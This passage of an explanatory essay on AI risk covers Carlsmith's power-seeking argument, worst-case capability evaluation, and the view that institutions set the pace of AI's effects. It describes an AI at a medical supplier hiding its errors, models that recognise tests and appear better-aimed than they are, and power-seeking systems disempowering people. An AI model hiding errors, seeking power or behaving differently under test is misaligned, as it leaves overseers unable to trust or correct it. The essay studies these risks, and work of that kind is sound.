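- systems that don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use;
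- some of the systems in use will seek power and do great damage;
- this will grow until people have permanently lost power;
- losing power in this way would be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith put the chance of all six premises coming true by 2070 at about 5%, and later raised it to more than 10%. If any of the last five is false, the argument fails no matter how capable AI becomes.

The example of the medical supplier's AI also supports this view. Most of the outcomes in the table happen because the AI tries to hide its errors. If it tried to report them, its skill at persuasion would help it explain what had gone wrong, and its skill at hacking would help it find faults in the supplier's software. Deployment also matters, because hiding errors is much less dangerous when the AI is checked hourly and has no access to other systems.

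A developer can't see a model's aims directly, and a model that recognises tests may appear to have better aims than it does. Some users may also have harmful aims. If 100 million people use a model and one in ten million would try to make a biological weapon, that is ten people. A model with good aims might refuse to help them, but they could turn to a model whose weights have been stolen or published and train it not to refuse.

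Shevlane and colleagues deal with this by assuming the worst about aims when they judge abilities. They would treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities were enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that a malicious user had access to it or that the model itself had bad aims. A developer would then need strong evidence about the model's behaviour, and strong protection against misuse, before releasing it. This seems better than considering only aims or only abilities, because testers can measure a model's abilities and use the results to decide how much evidence they need about its aims, which they can't measure.

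### Institutions set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think people and organisations will limit how fast this happens more than the technology does. In medicine, for example, AI may discover drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years, so the important question is whether regulators and researchers can make the trials faster without making them less safe.

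The idea develops an argument from *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet. Those technologies were also transformative, but people controlled how they were used. Kapoor and colleagues now also call for studies of automated AI research. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected scientific papers written by AI agents.

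On this view, the most dangerous ability is the one society is least prepared for, so the answer can change even if AI does not. Faster software repairs would reduce the danger from hacking, and stricter checks on DNA orders would reduce the danger from biological weapons. Kapoor and colleagues call this kind of resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. It protects against every model, including those whose developers ignore safety rules.

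Institutions slow some uses of AI much more than others. A hospital needs approval, training and a budget before it can use AI to treat patients, while a criminal who uses AI to attack the hospital needs none of these. Slow institutions may therefore delay the benefits and defences more than the attacks. AI companies can also adopt new models for their own research within days, so outside institutions may have little influence on how quickly AI research becomes automated.

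The risk from software flaws depends on how fast attackers can find them and how fast defenders can fix them. If a hospital takes a month to install a security update, attackers have a month to use the flaw it fixes. An AI that cuts the time needed to find such flaws from weeks to hours makes that month much more dangerous, but the hospital can remove most of the added danger by installing updates within a day.
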